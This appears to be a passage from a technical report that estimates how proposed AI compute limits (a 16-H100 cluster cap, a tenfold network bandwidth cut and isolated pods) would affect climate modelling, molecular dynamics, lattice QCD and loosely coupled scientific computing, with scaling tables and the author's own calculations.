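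| Model | Spacing | Hardware | Simulated days per day | Rescaled to 1.25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICAM | 3.5 km | 40,960 CPU nodes | about 365 | 17 |
| SCREAM | 3.25 km | 32,768 GPUs | 458 | 26 |
| SD3 | 1.5 km | 24,576 GPUs | 205.7 | 119 |
| ICON | 1.25 km | 20,480 superchips | 145.7 | 145.7 |

Of the two newest models, SD3 has the higher reported speed, but ICON does more computation per simulated day. ICON also includes a full ocean, while SD3 has only a simple surface layer and SCREAM uses sea temperatures supplied as input. In SCREAM's first tests on Frontier, E3SM (2023) found that adding land and ice to the atmosphere slowed the model by 29 percent. The table can't be used to rank the programs themselves because the hardware differs too much. The NICAM figure is also less certain because Klocke and colleagues got it from a personal communication.

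### The tenfold bandwidth cut

How much ICON would lose from slower links depends on how much data each chip sends per step. When the model runs on 20,480 chips, each chip holds about 16,400 columns, roughly a 128-by-128 square. If the halo is two cells wide, each value takes 8 bytes, and each 10-second step needs 60 exchanges of a full three-dimensional variable, then each chip sends 0.74 MB per exchange and 44 MB per step (own arithmetic).

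The count of 60 is the least certain of these inputs, but it agrees with measurements. Hoefler and colleagues recorded ICON's messages in smaller runs with 70 levels and fitted a formula to the volume. Scaled to 90 levels, it gives

$$V \approx \frac{90}{70}\cdot\frac{5 \times 757 + 1376 + 950}{\Delta x\,\sqrt{P}}\ \text{MB}$$

per chip and step, where $\Delta x$ is the spacing in kilometres and $P$ the number of chips. The three terms in the numerator stand for the airflow solver, which runs five times per step, the transport of substances, and the physics. For the 20,480-chip run this also comes to 44 MB.

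The table applies the formula to three of the runs on JUPITER. The calculations are this report's own, based on the published speeds, and assume that all traffic crosses the scale-out network and that no communication overlaps with computation.

| Superchips | Time per step | Data per chip | Transfer time, before and after the cut | Simulated days per day, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
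| 2,048 | 306 ms | 139 MB | 5.6 and 56 ms | 33 and 28 |
| 4,096 | 168 ms | 98 MB | 3.9 and 39 ms | 60 and 49 |
| 20,480 | 69 ms | 44 MB | 1.8 and 18 ms | 146 and 118 |

The runs would take 16 to 23 percent longer. The loss could be close to zero if the model overlapped data transfers well with computation, because even the longer transfers would take much less time than the computation. ICON's newer software can overlap them to some degree. Bianco, Ehrengruber and colleagues (*Integrating a Python Dynamical core into ICON*, 2026) rewrote the airflow solver with a communication library that supports overlap, and their version of the model reached 160 simulated days per day at 2.5 km resolution.

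The tenfold bandwidth cut is far more likely to cause a loss of around 20 percent than the sixfold slowdown that the scaling results could also suggest. Only a test on a throttled network could confirm this. With ten times as many chips, each step should have taken 31 ms, but it took 69. If all of the extra 38 ms were data transfer, the cut would make the run six times slower. But each chip would then have to send about 950 MB per step, more than twenty times what the formula gives (own arithmetic). A better explanation, from Klocke and colleagues, is that a GPU with too few columns can't use its full computing power. Latency and software overhead probably account for much of the rest.

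Other models may be more sensitive than ICON to network limits. SD3 ran only 3.1 times faster on eight times as many GPUs, and Liang and colleagues mainly blame communication. Letting the GPUs exchange data without going through the CPU's memory made SD3 19 percent faster. *legoESM* (2026), which presents a new modular Earth system model, reports that one of the model's grids ran slower as nodes were added on an ordinary TCP network, and that communication limited spectral transforms on several GPUs. The ICON estimate doesn't apply to spectral models, which describe the atmosphere as a sum of waves that span the globe, so each conversion between waves and grid points needs data from everywhere.

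A limit that also added latency would slow these models more. Shen and colleagues predict that with an extra 100 µs per message, latency would account for more than a quarter of ICON's run time on 256 CPU nodes with a ring allreduce.

### The 16-H100 cap

The 1.25 km model could not start under the 16-H100 cap, because its state alone is about seven times the permitted 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. A running model also stores intermediate results and copies of neighbouring cells. The smallest successful run used 2,048 superchips with 197 TB of GPU memory in total, 154 times the limit.

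If the model needs all of that memory, each column takes up about 590 KB. The cap would then allow 2.2 million columns, enough for a global grid with a spacing of about 15 km. Hoefler and colleagues measured higher memory use in the CPU version, about 1 MB per column, which would widen the spacing to about 20 km (all own arithmetic). Programmers could probably reduce the memory used per column, but a 1.25 km grid would require them to cut it by a factor of more than a hundred.

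The cap would mainly reduce resolution, and speed would be much less of a problem. Thirteen GH200s fit under the memory limit, and at 15 km resolution each would handle about as many grid columns as each chip did in the 2,048-chip run. With time steps twelve times as long, the model could simulate about 400 days per day (own arithmetic), which is fast enough for simulations of several decades.

A weather service could also use its 2.2 million columns for one region. At 1.25 km resolution, they would cover 3.3 million square kilometres, about the area of India (own arithmetic). The service would still need a coarser global model to supply the weather at the region's edges, and Saint-Martin and colleagues note that this nesting causes numerical problems.

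Joining many small clusters would get around the memory limit, but the MIRI draft would count them as a single cluster because they work on one job. Without that rule, 158 clusters of 13 superchips could share the 1.25 km run. If each could send 25 Gbit/s to the others, it would need 0.16 seconds to send its roughly 500 MB per step. The run would be only about 1.5 times slower than on 2,048 superchips in one machine (own arithmetic, ignoring extra latency). The single-cluster rule would therefore harm ICON far more than the 25 Gbit/s limit.

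### Isolated pods

The 1.25 km run needs 16 pods of 128 superchips. Each pod would have to send about 1.6 GB to its neighbours per time step, which would take three and a half hours at 1 Mbit/s. Simulating a single day would take more than three years (own arithmetic).

A 5 km global model should fit in one pod and run at roughly 80 to 130 simulated days per day, depending on the time step (own arithmetic). Getting the results out would be harder. One snapshot of one variable at 5 km, with 90 levels and two bytes per value, is 3.8 GB. The outside link could carry fewer than three such snapshots a day, while the model simulated several months of climate. Researchers would have to analyse the data inside the pod and export only summaries, or carry disks out if inspectors agreed.

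Forecasters would have the same problem with incoming data. A starting state of five variables at full resolution would take 42 hours to arrive, so the forecast would begin almost two days late. A 25 km version would take under two hours (own arithmetic), but the model would then have to develop the finer detail itself.

### CPUs as a way around the limits

Saint-Martin and colleagues simulated 124 years of global climate, from 1976 to 2099, at 2.6 km resolution without accelerators. They used 110 CPU nodes at a European forecasting centre and simulated 200 days of climate per day of computing. They ran four segments of about 30 years, each of which took about two months. The project used about 2 percent of the annual computing budget of Météo-France, the French weather service.

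All three test limits apply only to accelerators, so this run could continue. Even if a treaty counted CPUs by their arithmetic speed, 110 such nodes have only about the computing capacity of one H100 (our calculation, assuming 32 operations per core per cycle). CPUs can compete with accelerators here because climate models spend most of their time moving data in and out of memory rather than doing arithmetic.

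The French model, ARP-GEM2, is a partial substitute for the GPU runs. It has no ocean of its own and takes sea temperatures from a coarser climate model. It also assumes that pressure at each height depends only on the weight of the air above, which allows longer time steps. Liang and colleagues consider that assumption invalid at grid spacings below 4 km because it misses the strong vertical acceleration in storms. Even so, ARP-GEM2's errors in six basic quantities, including rainfall and cloud cover, were among the smallest when compared with 40 CMIP6 models. CPUs also needed 4.4 times as much power as GPUs in Klocke and colleagues' comparison at 10 km grid spacing.

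### Can AI weather models replace the large runs?

AI weather models could reduce the loss because they need far fewer chips than physics models. The best ones now rival operational forecasts at a grid spacing of about 25 km and in six-hour steps, according to *Scaling Storm-Resolving Atmospheric AI Simulation to the Entire Planet* (Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026). Similar models, called emulators because they learn to reproduce a physics model's output, have run stably for simulated decades and even a century.

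Hu and colleagues built STRATA, an emulator of SCREAM with a grid spacing of 4.9 km. It predicts the atmosphere ten minutes ahead on overlapping tiles 576 km across, computing each tile separately, then blends them into a global map. Sound travels only about 200 km in ten minutes, so almost everything that can affect the middle of a tile is already inside it. STRATA therefore depends very little on the network, whereas ICON would need exchanges between chips in each of the 300 substeps it takes to simulate the same ten minutes. STRATA's efficiency stayed as high as 98 percent when the researchers went from 8 to 512 GPUs.

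On 16 H100s, the most the cap allows, STRATA simulates 23.6 days per day of running time. It also produces over 50 times as many simulated days per unit of energy as SCREAM. STRATA is a promising short-range tool but far from being a climate model, because researchers tested it only on 24-hour forecasts, and large-scale errors grew during that time.

STRATA also depends on the kind of machine that the cap would ban. It was trained on 17 days of SCREAM output, taken from a 28-day set. At SCREAM's record speed, Frontier could produce all 28 days in about an hour and a half (own arithmetic). A few hours on a large machine could therefore support a lot of work on small ones. Climate emulators would need much more data, covering many years and different levels of CO2. Hoefler and colleagues called the lack of high-resolution training data the biggest obstacle to accurate machine-learning models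 in this field. Many weather models are trained on ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physics model, but its grid spacing of about 28 km is too coarse to represent many important clouds.

Climate projections pose a further difficulty for an emulator trained on past weather, because its training data include no examples of a world three degrees warmer. It may extrapolate correctly, but no observations exist to check it against, and a stable hundred-year run shows only that its errors don't grow out of control. Physics models have a similar weakness in their parameterisations, which scientists adjust to the present climate. A kilometre-scale model has less of this problem because it calculates the largest storms directly. Researchers could train emulators on simulations of a warmer world, but they would first need a physics model to produce them.

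Combining physics and AI models already works well for forecasts. SD3's operational system blends physics forecasts at 12 km with the output of AI models and uses the result to steer its own large-scale weather patterns. In 730 forecasts between March 2025 and February 2026, the 12 km version predicted pressure patterns over the Northern Hemisphere better than the main European and American physics models. Liang and colleagues' smallest test at 12 km used 48 GPUs, with 2.4 times the memory that the cap allows (own arithmetic). Good forecasts of large-scale weather would therefore probably still be possible under the cap, at a slightly coarser resolution.

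### Late or coarse results

Super Typhoon Ragasa in 2025 illustrates what forecasters would lose with a coarser grid. SD3's 12 km forecast closely matched the storm's observed track. The 1.5 km simulation also reproduced the wall of cloud around the eye and the spiral rain bands seen in satellite images. People deciding whether to evacuate a coast need the track first, but local wind and rain depend on these finer features.

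Delay would matter less under the tenfold cut. At ICON's top speed, a ten-day forecast takes 1.6 hours, and it would take about two hours after the cut (own arithmetic). Users with fixed deadlines might still notice the delay. These include renewable-energy operators in 18 countries, who use SD3's forecasts to make market bids and balance the grid, according to Liang and colleagues.

Climate projections can usually wait longer. Klocke and colleagues calculate that JUPITER could run three thirty-year simulations of each of two future warming scenarios in about half a year. The tenfold cut would add five or six weeks (own arithmetic), a small delay for a study of the coming decades.

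Having only coarse projections would be a more lasting loss, particularly for small islands and mountainous regions. Saint-Martin and colleagues compared future rainfall in their 2.6 km simulation with rainfall in the coarser model that supplied its sea temperatures. The global patterns were similar, but over French overseas islands the finer simulation showed changes that would be difficult or impossible to anticipate from the coarser model, or even from the whole CMIP6 collection. On a 15 km grid, an island like Moorea in French Polynesia would still be about the size of a single cell.

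## What would molecular dynamics and lattice QCD lose?

The climate model ICON spends most of each step computing, so a slower network would delay it fairly little. Molecular dynamics and lattice QCD, two other heavy users of supercomputers, are more sensitive to network performance. Molecular dynamics follows the motion of individual atoms in proteins, liquids and metals, and its small messages must arrive within microseconds. Lattice QCD calculates how quarks and gluons bind into particles such as the proton, and its programs can keep a 200 Gbit/s link full.

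### Why molecular dynamics depends on latency

A molecular dynamics program calculates the force on every atom, moves all the atoms a tiny distance, then repeats. Each step covers only a few femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10^-15 seconds), but a protein may need microseconds or milliseconds to change shape. Shim, Greskamp and colleagues (2022), in *The Specialized High-Performance Network on Anton 3*, write that simulations often need several billion steps. The steps have to run one after another because each starts from the positions the previous one produced.

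A protein has a fixed number of atoms, so biologists can't use extra chips to add detail the way climate scientists can by refining their grid. Extra chips help biologists only by computing each step faster, and GROMACS, one of the most widely used programs in the field, already needs only 100 to 200 µs per step at its fastest.

GROMACS assigns each GPU the atoms in one region of space. In every step, a GPU receives the positions of nearby atoms from its neighbours and later sends back the forces on them. When the program divides space in all three directions, positions and forces each travel in three stages, and some data can't be sent until data from an earlier stage has arrived. Ten extra microseconds at each of the six stages would lengthen a 150 µs step by 40 percent (own arithmetic).

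### The GROMACS tests

Much of the existing delay comes from software. In the conventional version of GROMACS, the CPU waits for the GPU to finish a calculation, starts sending the data, and waits again before launching the next calculation. In September 2025, developers from Nvidia and Sweden's KTH presented a version in which the GPUs send the data themselves, and immediately send any that doesn't depend on an earlier stage.

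*Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* reports tests on mixtures of water and ethanol with 45,000 to 46 million atoms. The developers used up to 1,152 H100 GPUs in a cluster with 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand. The new version was up to 1.5 times faster within one server and up to 1.3 times faster across servers. On an NVL72 rack, where NVLink also connects the servers, they put the gain at up to 2 times, but this figure is less certain because it relies on early data. They couldn't run the conventional version reliably on the rack.

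The smallest system reached 1,649 simulated nanoseconds per day on four GPUs, up from 1,126. Even at that speed, simulating one millisecond would take 20 months (own arithmetic).

Better communication can't shorten the steps indefinitely. Speed peaked at around 20,000 atoms per GPU, both on NVLink alone and with InfiniBand. With fewer atoms than that, an H100 doesn't have enough work to keep all its processors busy.

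The tests probably understate how much real simulations depend on the network, because they used a simplified treatment of long-range electric forces. The more demanding method, particle-mesh Ewald, relies on three-dimensional Fourier transforms, in which every GPU needs data from many others. The developers have not yet redesigned that part of the communication.

### Molecular dynamics under the three limits

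At 20,000 atoms per GPU, a system of 320,000 atoms can make good use of at most 16 H100s (own arithmetic). Simulations of biological molecules commonly have tens to hundreds of thousands of atoms, so the 16-H100 cap would slow most of them little or not at all. It would slow simulations with millions of atoms much more, and these are becoming more common. The developers simulated 23 million atoms at 716 nanoseconds per day on 1,152 GPUs. On 16, the same simulation would be roughly 13 times slower (own arithmetic, extrapolated from the four-GPU results), but it would still fit in memory, unlike the 1.25 km climate model.

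Isolated pods would do less harm. A pod of 128 H100s has enough GPUs for about 2.6 million atoms, and it would run the 23-million-atom system about half as fast as 1,152 GPUs would. Results could also leave the pod at a useful rate. The positions of a million atoms take up 12 MB, so even a 1 Mbit/s link could export 900 such snapshots a day (all own arithmetic).

The tenfold bandwidth cut would slow molecular dynamics more than one might expect from its small messages. On 32 H100s, a system of 720,000 atoms ran at 1,103 nanoseconds per day, or about 157 µs per step if each step covers two femtoseconds. At the density of water and with a one-nanometre cutoff for short-range forces, each GPU would exchange about 310 KB per step. Sending this much data takes 12 µs at 200 Gbit/s and 125 µs at 20 Gbit/s, so each step would take about 1.7 times as long if communication did not overlap with computation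 (own arithmetic).

The real slowdown should be smaller, because some of this data travels over NVLink inside the servers. But a 1.7-fold slowdown would reduce the speed to about 650 nanoseconds per day, which a single eight-GPU server could probably reach without an outside network. An NVL72 rack would avoid the loss. In the tests, 32 of its GPUs simulated the same system at about 1,260 nanoseconds per day using only NVLink (own calculation from the reported efficiency).

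Materials scientists have more use for very large machines, since a simulated block of metal can contain any number of atoms. *LAMMPS-KOKKOS* (2025) describes tests of another molecular dynamics program, LAMMPS, on up to 8,192 nodes of Frontier and El Capitan. With two of the three force models, LAMMPS reached about 1,000 steps per second at any problem size, given enough nodes. With the third, which can simulate chemical reactions, it never exceeded 100 steps per second. Under either size limit, scientists who now use thousands of nodes would have to simulate fewer atoms or run far fewer steps.

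Some of this work could move to CPUs, which the test limits don't cover. *Scaling Molecular Dynamics with ab initio Accuracy to 149 Nanoseconds per Day* (2024) reports a simulation of 540,000 copper atoms on 12,000 CPU nodes, with about one atom per core. The computed forces were nearly as accurate as those from quantum-mechanical calculations.

### Special-purpose and wafer-scale machines

D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, avoids ordinary networks by building its own computers for molecular dynamics. Its Anton 3 has up to 512 chips, each linked directly to six neighbours. A message between neighbouring chips takes as little as 55 nanoseconds, compared with about a microsecond on InfiniBand. Atoms move very little in one step, so the chips send only the change in each position, which helps halve the traffic. According to Shim and colleagues, Anton 3 was more than 100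 times faster than any general-purpose supercomputer of its time.

Whether a cap would ban Anton 3 depends on which chips the cap counts. The machine has 512 chips, four times as many as an isolated pod allows, and each can send about 2,800 Gbit/s, over 100 times the 25 Gbit/s limit. But it is nearly useless for training AI, because the memory blocks beside its processors total only 38 GB, less than half the memory of one H100 (own arithmetic), and much of its arithmetic hardware can only calculate forces between atoms. The MIRI draft counts AI chips, so it would probably exempt Anton 3, but a rule that counted all closely linked processors would shut the machine down.

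Cerebras, a US chip company, puts the network on the chip itself. Its WSE-3 is a single wafer-sized chip with 900,000 small cores in a grid. *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) gives the combined speed of the links between cores as 215 million GB per second, while the connections to the outside are ordinary 100 Gbit/s Ethernet. Cerebras designed the wafers for AI, but *Unstructured Hydrodynamics on Spatial Dataflow Architectures* (2026) cites their use for molecular dynamics and seismic processing. The wafers also suit the Fourier transforms that spread data so widely. In *Wafer-Scale Fast Fourier Transforms* (2022), about a third of an earlier wafer matched a supercomputer that draws tens of megawatts.

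A WSE-3 has 44 GB of memory on the wafer, about half as much as one H100. Its peak speed is 125 × 10^15 operations per second, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a figure that assumes the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. Measured the same way, an H100 reaches about 2 × 10^15, so one wafer equals about 60 H100s (own arithmetic). The 16-H100 cap would therefore ban even one wafer. The isolated-pod limit counts accelerators, so it would allow 128 wafers, equal in peak speed to about 8,000 H100s. The tenfold cut wouldn't slow a simulation that fits on one wafer, because its messages stay on the wafer.

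### How lattice QCD works

Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) is the theory of the strong force, which holds quarks together. Inside a proton this force is too strong for the usual approximations, so physicists replace continuous space and time with a four-dimensional grid, or lattice, and solve the theory numerically. They need the results to interpret experiments, including measurements of the muon's magnetism that might reveal unknown particles. *Future Requirements of Lattice Field Theory Calculations on European High-Performance Computing Facilities* (Aarts, Bali and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern lattices have between 10 million and a billion points. A common size is 96³ × 192, with 192 points along the time dimension.

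The first step is to generate configurations, snapshots of the gluon field over the whole lattice. A single snapshot has no physical meaning, so physicists average over many. The program makes each configuration by changing the previous one, then accepting or rejecting the result at random with odds set by the theory, so the configurations form a long chain that has to run in order. The second step, measuring particle properties on finished configurations, splits easily into separate jobs.

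Most of the computing time goes into the Dirac operator, a huge matrix that describes how quarks move through the gluon field. It connects each lattice point to its eight nearest neighbours, two in each dimension. To find out how the quarks affect the gluons, the program must solve equations containing this matrix, which is far too large to invert directly. Instead, an iterative solver starts with a guess, applies the operator to measure the error, improves the guess, and repeats. Finer lattices need more iterations. Every application of the operator needs a halo exchange, and the solver regularly sums numbers over the whole machine.

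### Scaling measurements

Tests of the lattice code HiRep show how much the size of each chip's block affects performance. Drach, Martins and colleagues (*High-Performance Simulations of Higher Representations of Wilson Fermions*, 2025) timed the code's Dirac operator on LUMI, a Finnish supercomputer with AMD GPUs. Memory speed limits this kind of code, so they measured performance as a share of peak memory bandwidth. Each of LUMI's GPU cards contains two processors, which they counted as separate GPUs.

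| GPUs | Weak scaling, 48⁴ points per GPU | Strong scaling, 96⁴ points in total |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 58% | 60% |
| 128 | 56% | 49% |
| 256 | 55% | 36% |
| 1,024 | 55% | 15% |

Weak scaling was almost perfect, but under strong scaling, going from 128 to 1,024 GPUs made the operator only 2.4 times faster, because the computation became too short to hide the communication. *Scaling SU(2) to 1000 GPUs using HiRep* (Martins, Kjellgren and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier HiRep test, on a simpler theory than QCD, that also lost efficiency beyond 128 GPUs.

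Drach and colleagues got worse results on JUWELS, a German machine, even under weak scaling. Efficiency fell from 44 percent on 16 GPUs to 32 percent on 512. Each GPU had only 24⁴ lattice points, so a larger share of its data lay on the surface of its block.

How a program divides the lattice also affects its network needs. *TempLat* (Florio and Sattler, 2026) tested a new lattice program on a related three-dimensional problem. The program scaled nearly perfectly across the four GPUs of a server, but performance declined once traffic had to cross InfiniBand. Computing time per point stayed constant, while the time for halo exchange kept rising. The program cuts the lattice into long pencils, which have more surface than compact blocks. By the paper's formulas, blocks would need about half as much communication on 1,024 GPUs (own arithmetic).

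### The Dirac operator on a slower link

How much lattice QCD would lose from the tenfold cut follows from two quantities, the memory traffic inside the GPU and the data it sends out. *Solving Lattice QCD systems of equations using mixed precision solvers on GPUs* (2009) counts 1,320 operations and 1,440 bytes of memory traffic per lattice point in single precision. For a block of 32⁴ points on an H100 that moves 3 TB per second, one application of the operator takes

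$$\frac{32^4 \times 1{,}440\ \text{bytes}}{3\ \text{TB/s}} \approx 0.5\ \text{ms}$$

The block has eight faces of 32³ points each. A standard simplification halves the quark data that the GPU must send, to 48 bytes per point, so the total is

$$8 \times 32^3 \times 48\ \text{bytes} \approx 12.6\ \text{MB}$$

Sending this data takes 0.5 ms at 200 Gbit/s, the same time as the computation. The link is already fully used, and a tenfold cut in bandwidth would raise the transfer time to 5 ms. The table repeats the calculation for other block sizes. All these calculations are this report's own and assume that every face borders a GPU in another server.

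| Points per GPU | Computation | Transfer, before and after the cut | Slowdown, no overlap | Slowdown, perfect overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16⁴ | 0.03 ms | 0.06 and 0.6 ms | 7.0 | 10 |
| 32⁴ | 0.5 ms | 0.5 and 5.0 ms | 5.5 | 10 |
| 64⁴ | 8 ms | 4 and 40 ms | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 96⁴ | 41 ms | 14 and 136 ms | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Larger blocks reduce the loss, but even a block of 96⁴ points, about the largest that fits in an H100's memory, would run more than three times slower. Servers with several GPUs would do somewhat better. If eight GPUs in a server hold a 2 × 2 × 2 group of blocks, three of each block's eight faces stay on NVLink, and the slowdown for blocks of 32⁴ points with perfect overlap is about 6 times instead of 10. The complete program would also lose a little less than the operator alone, because some of the solver's work needs no network.

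Measurements support the claim that lattice QCD can use nearly all of its network bandwidth. In *Lattice QCD and the Computational Frontier*, Boyle, Bollweg and colleagues (2022) profiled a node with four A100s and four 200 Gbit/s network cards. Their program transferred 180 GB per second, out of a maximum of 200 counting both directions, and communication took almost exactly as long as the computation it overlapped with. They used a more computationally demanding description of quarks, with 32⁴ lattice points per node instead of per GPU.

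ICON would take only about 20 percent longer after the same cut. The Dirac operator sends 25 GB per second from each GPU, about 40 times as much as each chip sends in ICON's largest run (own arithmetic). It does only a few calculations per point before it needs data from neighbouring points again, and its four-dimensional blocks have more surface for their volume than three-dimensional blocks with the same side length.

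Lattice physicists have already seen network bandwidth fall relative to computing speed, though more slowly than it would under this cut. Boyle and colleagues compared the peak speed of supercomputer nodes with their network bandwidth. In 2004, IBM's BlueGene/L could perform about 3 operations for every byte its network carried, while Frontier could perform about 900 in 2022.

### Smaller clusters and longer chains

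The 16-H100 cap would mainly make lattice QCD slower. A lattice of 128³ × 256 points needs roughly 400 GB in single precision for the gluon field and a few quark fields, well under the 1,280 GB limit (own arithmetic), although some descriptions of quarks need far more memory. But the chain of configurations would take very long to compute. Boyle and colleagues estimated how many hours simulations with one of the more computationally demanding quark descriptions would take on a machine that sustains 10^18 operations per second. The last two columns assume that an H100 sustains 5 × 10^12 operations per second, twice the rate they measured per A100 (own arithmetic).

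| Lattice | Cost in exaflop-hours | 16 H100s | 128 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32³ × 64 | 1.5 | 2 years | 3 months |
| 64³ × 128 | 25 | 36 years | 4.5 years |
| 96³ × 192 | 120 | 170 years | 21 years |

A supercomputer that sustains a tenth of an exaflop could finish the largest of these in 50 days. Since 2022, better algorithms have probably reduced the computation needed, but not by enough to make that lattice practical on 16 chips.

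Physicists could run many shorter chains on separate clusters. Each chain has to settle into typical configurations before its output is usable, so every additional chain wastes some computing time. The waste is greatest for fine lattices, where successive configurations stay similar for longer. Generative AI models might eventually produce nearly independent configurations, which would reduce the need for long chains. According to Aarts and colleagues, most research on this approach still concerns physics models with fewer than four dimensions.

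Isolated pods would allow the small lattice and perhaps the middle one. They would also make it hard for groups to share configurations, which is now routine. A 96³ × 192 configuration in double precision is about 98 GB, which takes nine days to send at 1 Mbit/s (own arithmetic). Measurements would have to run in the pod that generated the configurations.

### Solvers that communicate less

Software could recover part of the loss from slower links. In *Solution of the Dirac equation in lattice QCD*, Lüscher showed that the Schwarz method works well for solving this equation. The method divides the lattice into blocks and finds an approximate solution inside each one without communication. It then exchanges the boundary data, corrects the blocks and repeats. An ordinary outer solver uses these rough answers to reach an accurate one.

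*Scaling Lattice QCD beyond 100 GPUs* (2011) adopted a version of this method because ordinary solvers could stall on as few as ten GPUs. *Lattice QCD with Domain Decomposition on Intel Xeon Phi Co-Processors* (2014) reports up to about ten iterations inside a block per exchange, which reduces communication by roughly the same factor. Sums over the whole machine become up to about 100 times less frequent. In the 32⁴ example, ten iterations give the GPU 5 ms of computation for each 5 ms transfer, so in the best case the tenfold cut would slow the calculation very little. The real gain is probably smaller because each block works with outdated information about its neighbours, and the solver may need more arithmetic to reach the same accuracy.

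The fastest current solvers, called multigrid solvers, need a fast, low-latency network even more than older ones did. They first find an approximate solution on a coarser lattice, then use it to speed up the solution on the fine one. Each chip has very little to compute between messages while working on the coarse lattice. According to Aarts and colleagues, multigrid solvers made one major lattice code, tmLQCD, about ten times faster. After a bandwidth cut, physicists might have to give up part of that gain to use a method that communicates less.

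## Which computing work would barely be affected?

Much computing, unlike lattice QCD, does not require chips to exchange data while it runs. Each job reads its input, computes alone and writes out a result. Network limits would hardly affect this loosely coupled work, as long as each job is small and its data can get in and out.

### A test for coupling

A simple test of whether a limit would affect a program is how much data the program must move per accelerator-hour of computing. The tenfold bandwidth cut allows 9 TB per accelerator-hour. Under the 16-H100 cap, a full cluster can exchange about 700 GB with the outside per H100-hour. An isolated pod can exchange only 3.5 MB per accelerator-hour (own arithmetic).

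The first three rows of the table follow from the estimates in the previous sections. The particle-physics row uses data rates from *The 200 Gbps Challenge* (2025), which tested analysis methods for the upgraded Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The other two rows are illustrations that assume 100 GB of raw data per human genome and 50 bytes to describe a molecule. All the arithmetic is our own.

| Work | Data per accelerator-hour | Exchanged with |
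|---|---|---|
| Lattice QCD, Dirac operator | 90 TB | other chips |
| Molecular dynamics, 720,000 atoms on 32 GPUs | 7 TB | other chips |
| ICON at 1.25 km on 20,480 superchips | 2.3 TB | other chips |
| Genomics, one genome per hour | 100 GB | storage |
| Particle-physics analysis, per CPU core | 45–90 GB | storage |
| Drug screening, ten molecules per second | 2 MB | storage |

How much the limits would affect a job depends on the timing of its data transfers as well as the amount of data. A late message can hold up every step of a molecular dynamics program, whereas a genomics job can load its whole input before it starts.

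The effect of a hardware failure also depends on how tightly a program is coupled. Graziani, Lusch and Messer (2026), in *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency*, point out that a fluid or Earth system simulation can't continue if it loses part of the simulated region when a node fails. The whole run has to restart from its last saved state. When a node fails during a million independent jobs, the operator reruns only the few that were on it.

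### Grids and volunteer computers

Particle physics is the classic example. Each collision in the LHC is independent of the others, so physicists can process them in any order and on any machine. *Optimisation of ATLAS computing resource usage through a modern HEP Benchmark Suite* (2025) puts the worldwide LHC grid at about 1.3 million CPU cores in 164 data centres. DUNE, a neutrino experiment based in the United States, plans to keep using this kind of grid computing as its main resource, according to *DUNE Software and Computing Research and Development* (2025).

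Computing centres call this high-throughput computing. They try to finish as many jobs as possible per month and care less about how quickly each one finishes. *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (Cochard and Simon, 2026) describes a French centre for particle physics and astrophysics that received 44.7 million jobs in a year on about 300 machines. A single user submitted more than a quarter of the jobs. The main job queue, which restricts each job to one machine, handled 99.5 percent of all jobs and 96.6 percent of the CPU time. Even the GPU jobs each ran on a single machine with four GPUs.

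The Open Science Pool similarly shares spare capacity among American universities. It completed 421 million jobs for 730 users in the year to May 2026 (Dorros, 2026, *OSPool Boasts 48% Growth in Users*). That is an average of almost 580,000 jobs per user (own arithmetic). Its predecessor helped search for gravitational waves in early 2016, running up to about 16,000 jobs at once (*Data Access for LIGO on the OSG*, 2017).

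Most of this work runs on CPUs, which none of the three test limits covers. Much university computing also runs on CPUs. The Ohio Supercomputer Center's *By the Numbers* lists over 331 million CPU core-hours and 3.1 million GPU-hours, although a GPU does far more arithmetic per hour than a CPU core.

Folding@home is more exposed because it relies heavily on GPUs. Volunteers run its short protein simulations on their home computers, which need only an ordinary internet connection. In 2020 the computers' combined speed passed 10^18 operations per second. But the MIRI draft counts chips that work together as one cluster, and a strict reading would make Folding@home one of the largest clusters in the world. Drafters could exempt jobs that exchange no data with each other, but they would need a way to check this, since AI developers can also train models over the internet with infrequent exchanges.

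### Other independent jobs

Molecular docking programs estimate how well a candidate drug fits into a protein. They score each molecule separately, and researchers need to keep only the best scores. An isolated pod could take in about 200 million molecules a day (own arithmetic), or 20 per second for each accelerator. That is probably enough for all but the fastest docking methods.

Genomics is just as easy to divide, since each person's genome is a separate job, but it involves far more data. Sending one genome's 100 GB into a pod would take nine days (own arithmetic). Film studios can likewise render each of the roughly 173,000 frames of a two-hour film on a different machine, but every machine needs the scene's detailed models and textures. The 16-H100 cap would disrupt both much less than isolated pods would.

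Engineers and scientists often run one program many times with different settings, for example to compare wing shapes. These parameter sweeps arrive at the computing centre in bursts of similar jobs. On Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, a job's place in such a burst determined its waiting time in more than 40 percent of cases, according to *How Much Does Submitting a Burst of Jobs Impact Waiting Time?* (2026).

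Weather services also repeat a forecast dozens of times from slightly different starting conditions to find out how uncertain it is. Fifty copies of the 15 km global model that fits under the 16-H100 cap would need 50 separate clusters, and each would finish a ten-day forecast in about 36 minutes (own arithmetic). The service would lose resolution but could keep all 50 forecasts. AI weather models need even fewer chips.

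Serving a language model that fits on one server is also loosely coupled work. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 GB at one byte per parameter, and an eight-GPU H100 server has 640 GB of GPU memory. To serve more users, a company can add servers that never exchange data with each other.

### How large are the jobs at computing centres?

Most jobs at large centres would fit under the 16-H100 cap, but the few that wouldn't often use most of the computing time. The best data come from Perlmutter, a supercomputer in Berkeley that serves many fields of science. Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) examined 118,276 of its jobs from July 2024 in *Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads*. Perlmutter's standard nodes have four GPUs with 40 GB of memory each, so eight nodes reach the cap's 1,280 GB memory limit. Together, those 32 GPUs are only about as fast as 10 H100s.

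Polaris, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, has similar nodes. *CQTwin* (Xu, Kurkure and colleagues, 2026) analysed Polaris's job records for 2023. On Frontier, each node has 512 GB of GPU memory, so the limit is two nodes. The table shows how much work would fit, calculated for this report from the published distributions.

| Machine | Largest job under the cap | Share of jobs that fit | Share of computing time that fits |
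|---|---|---|---|
| Perlmutter, July 2024 | 8 nodes | 93–98% | 39–62% |
| Polaris, 2023 | 8 nodes | 69% | under 6% |
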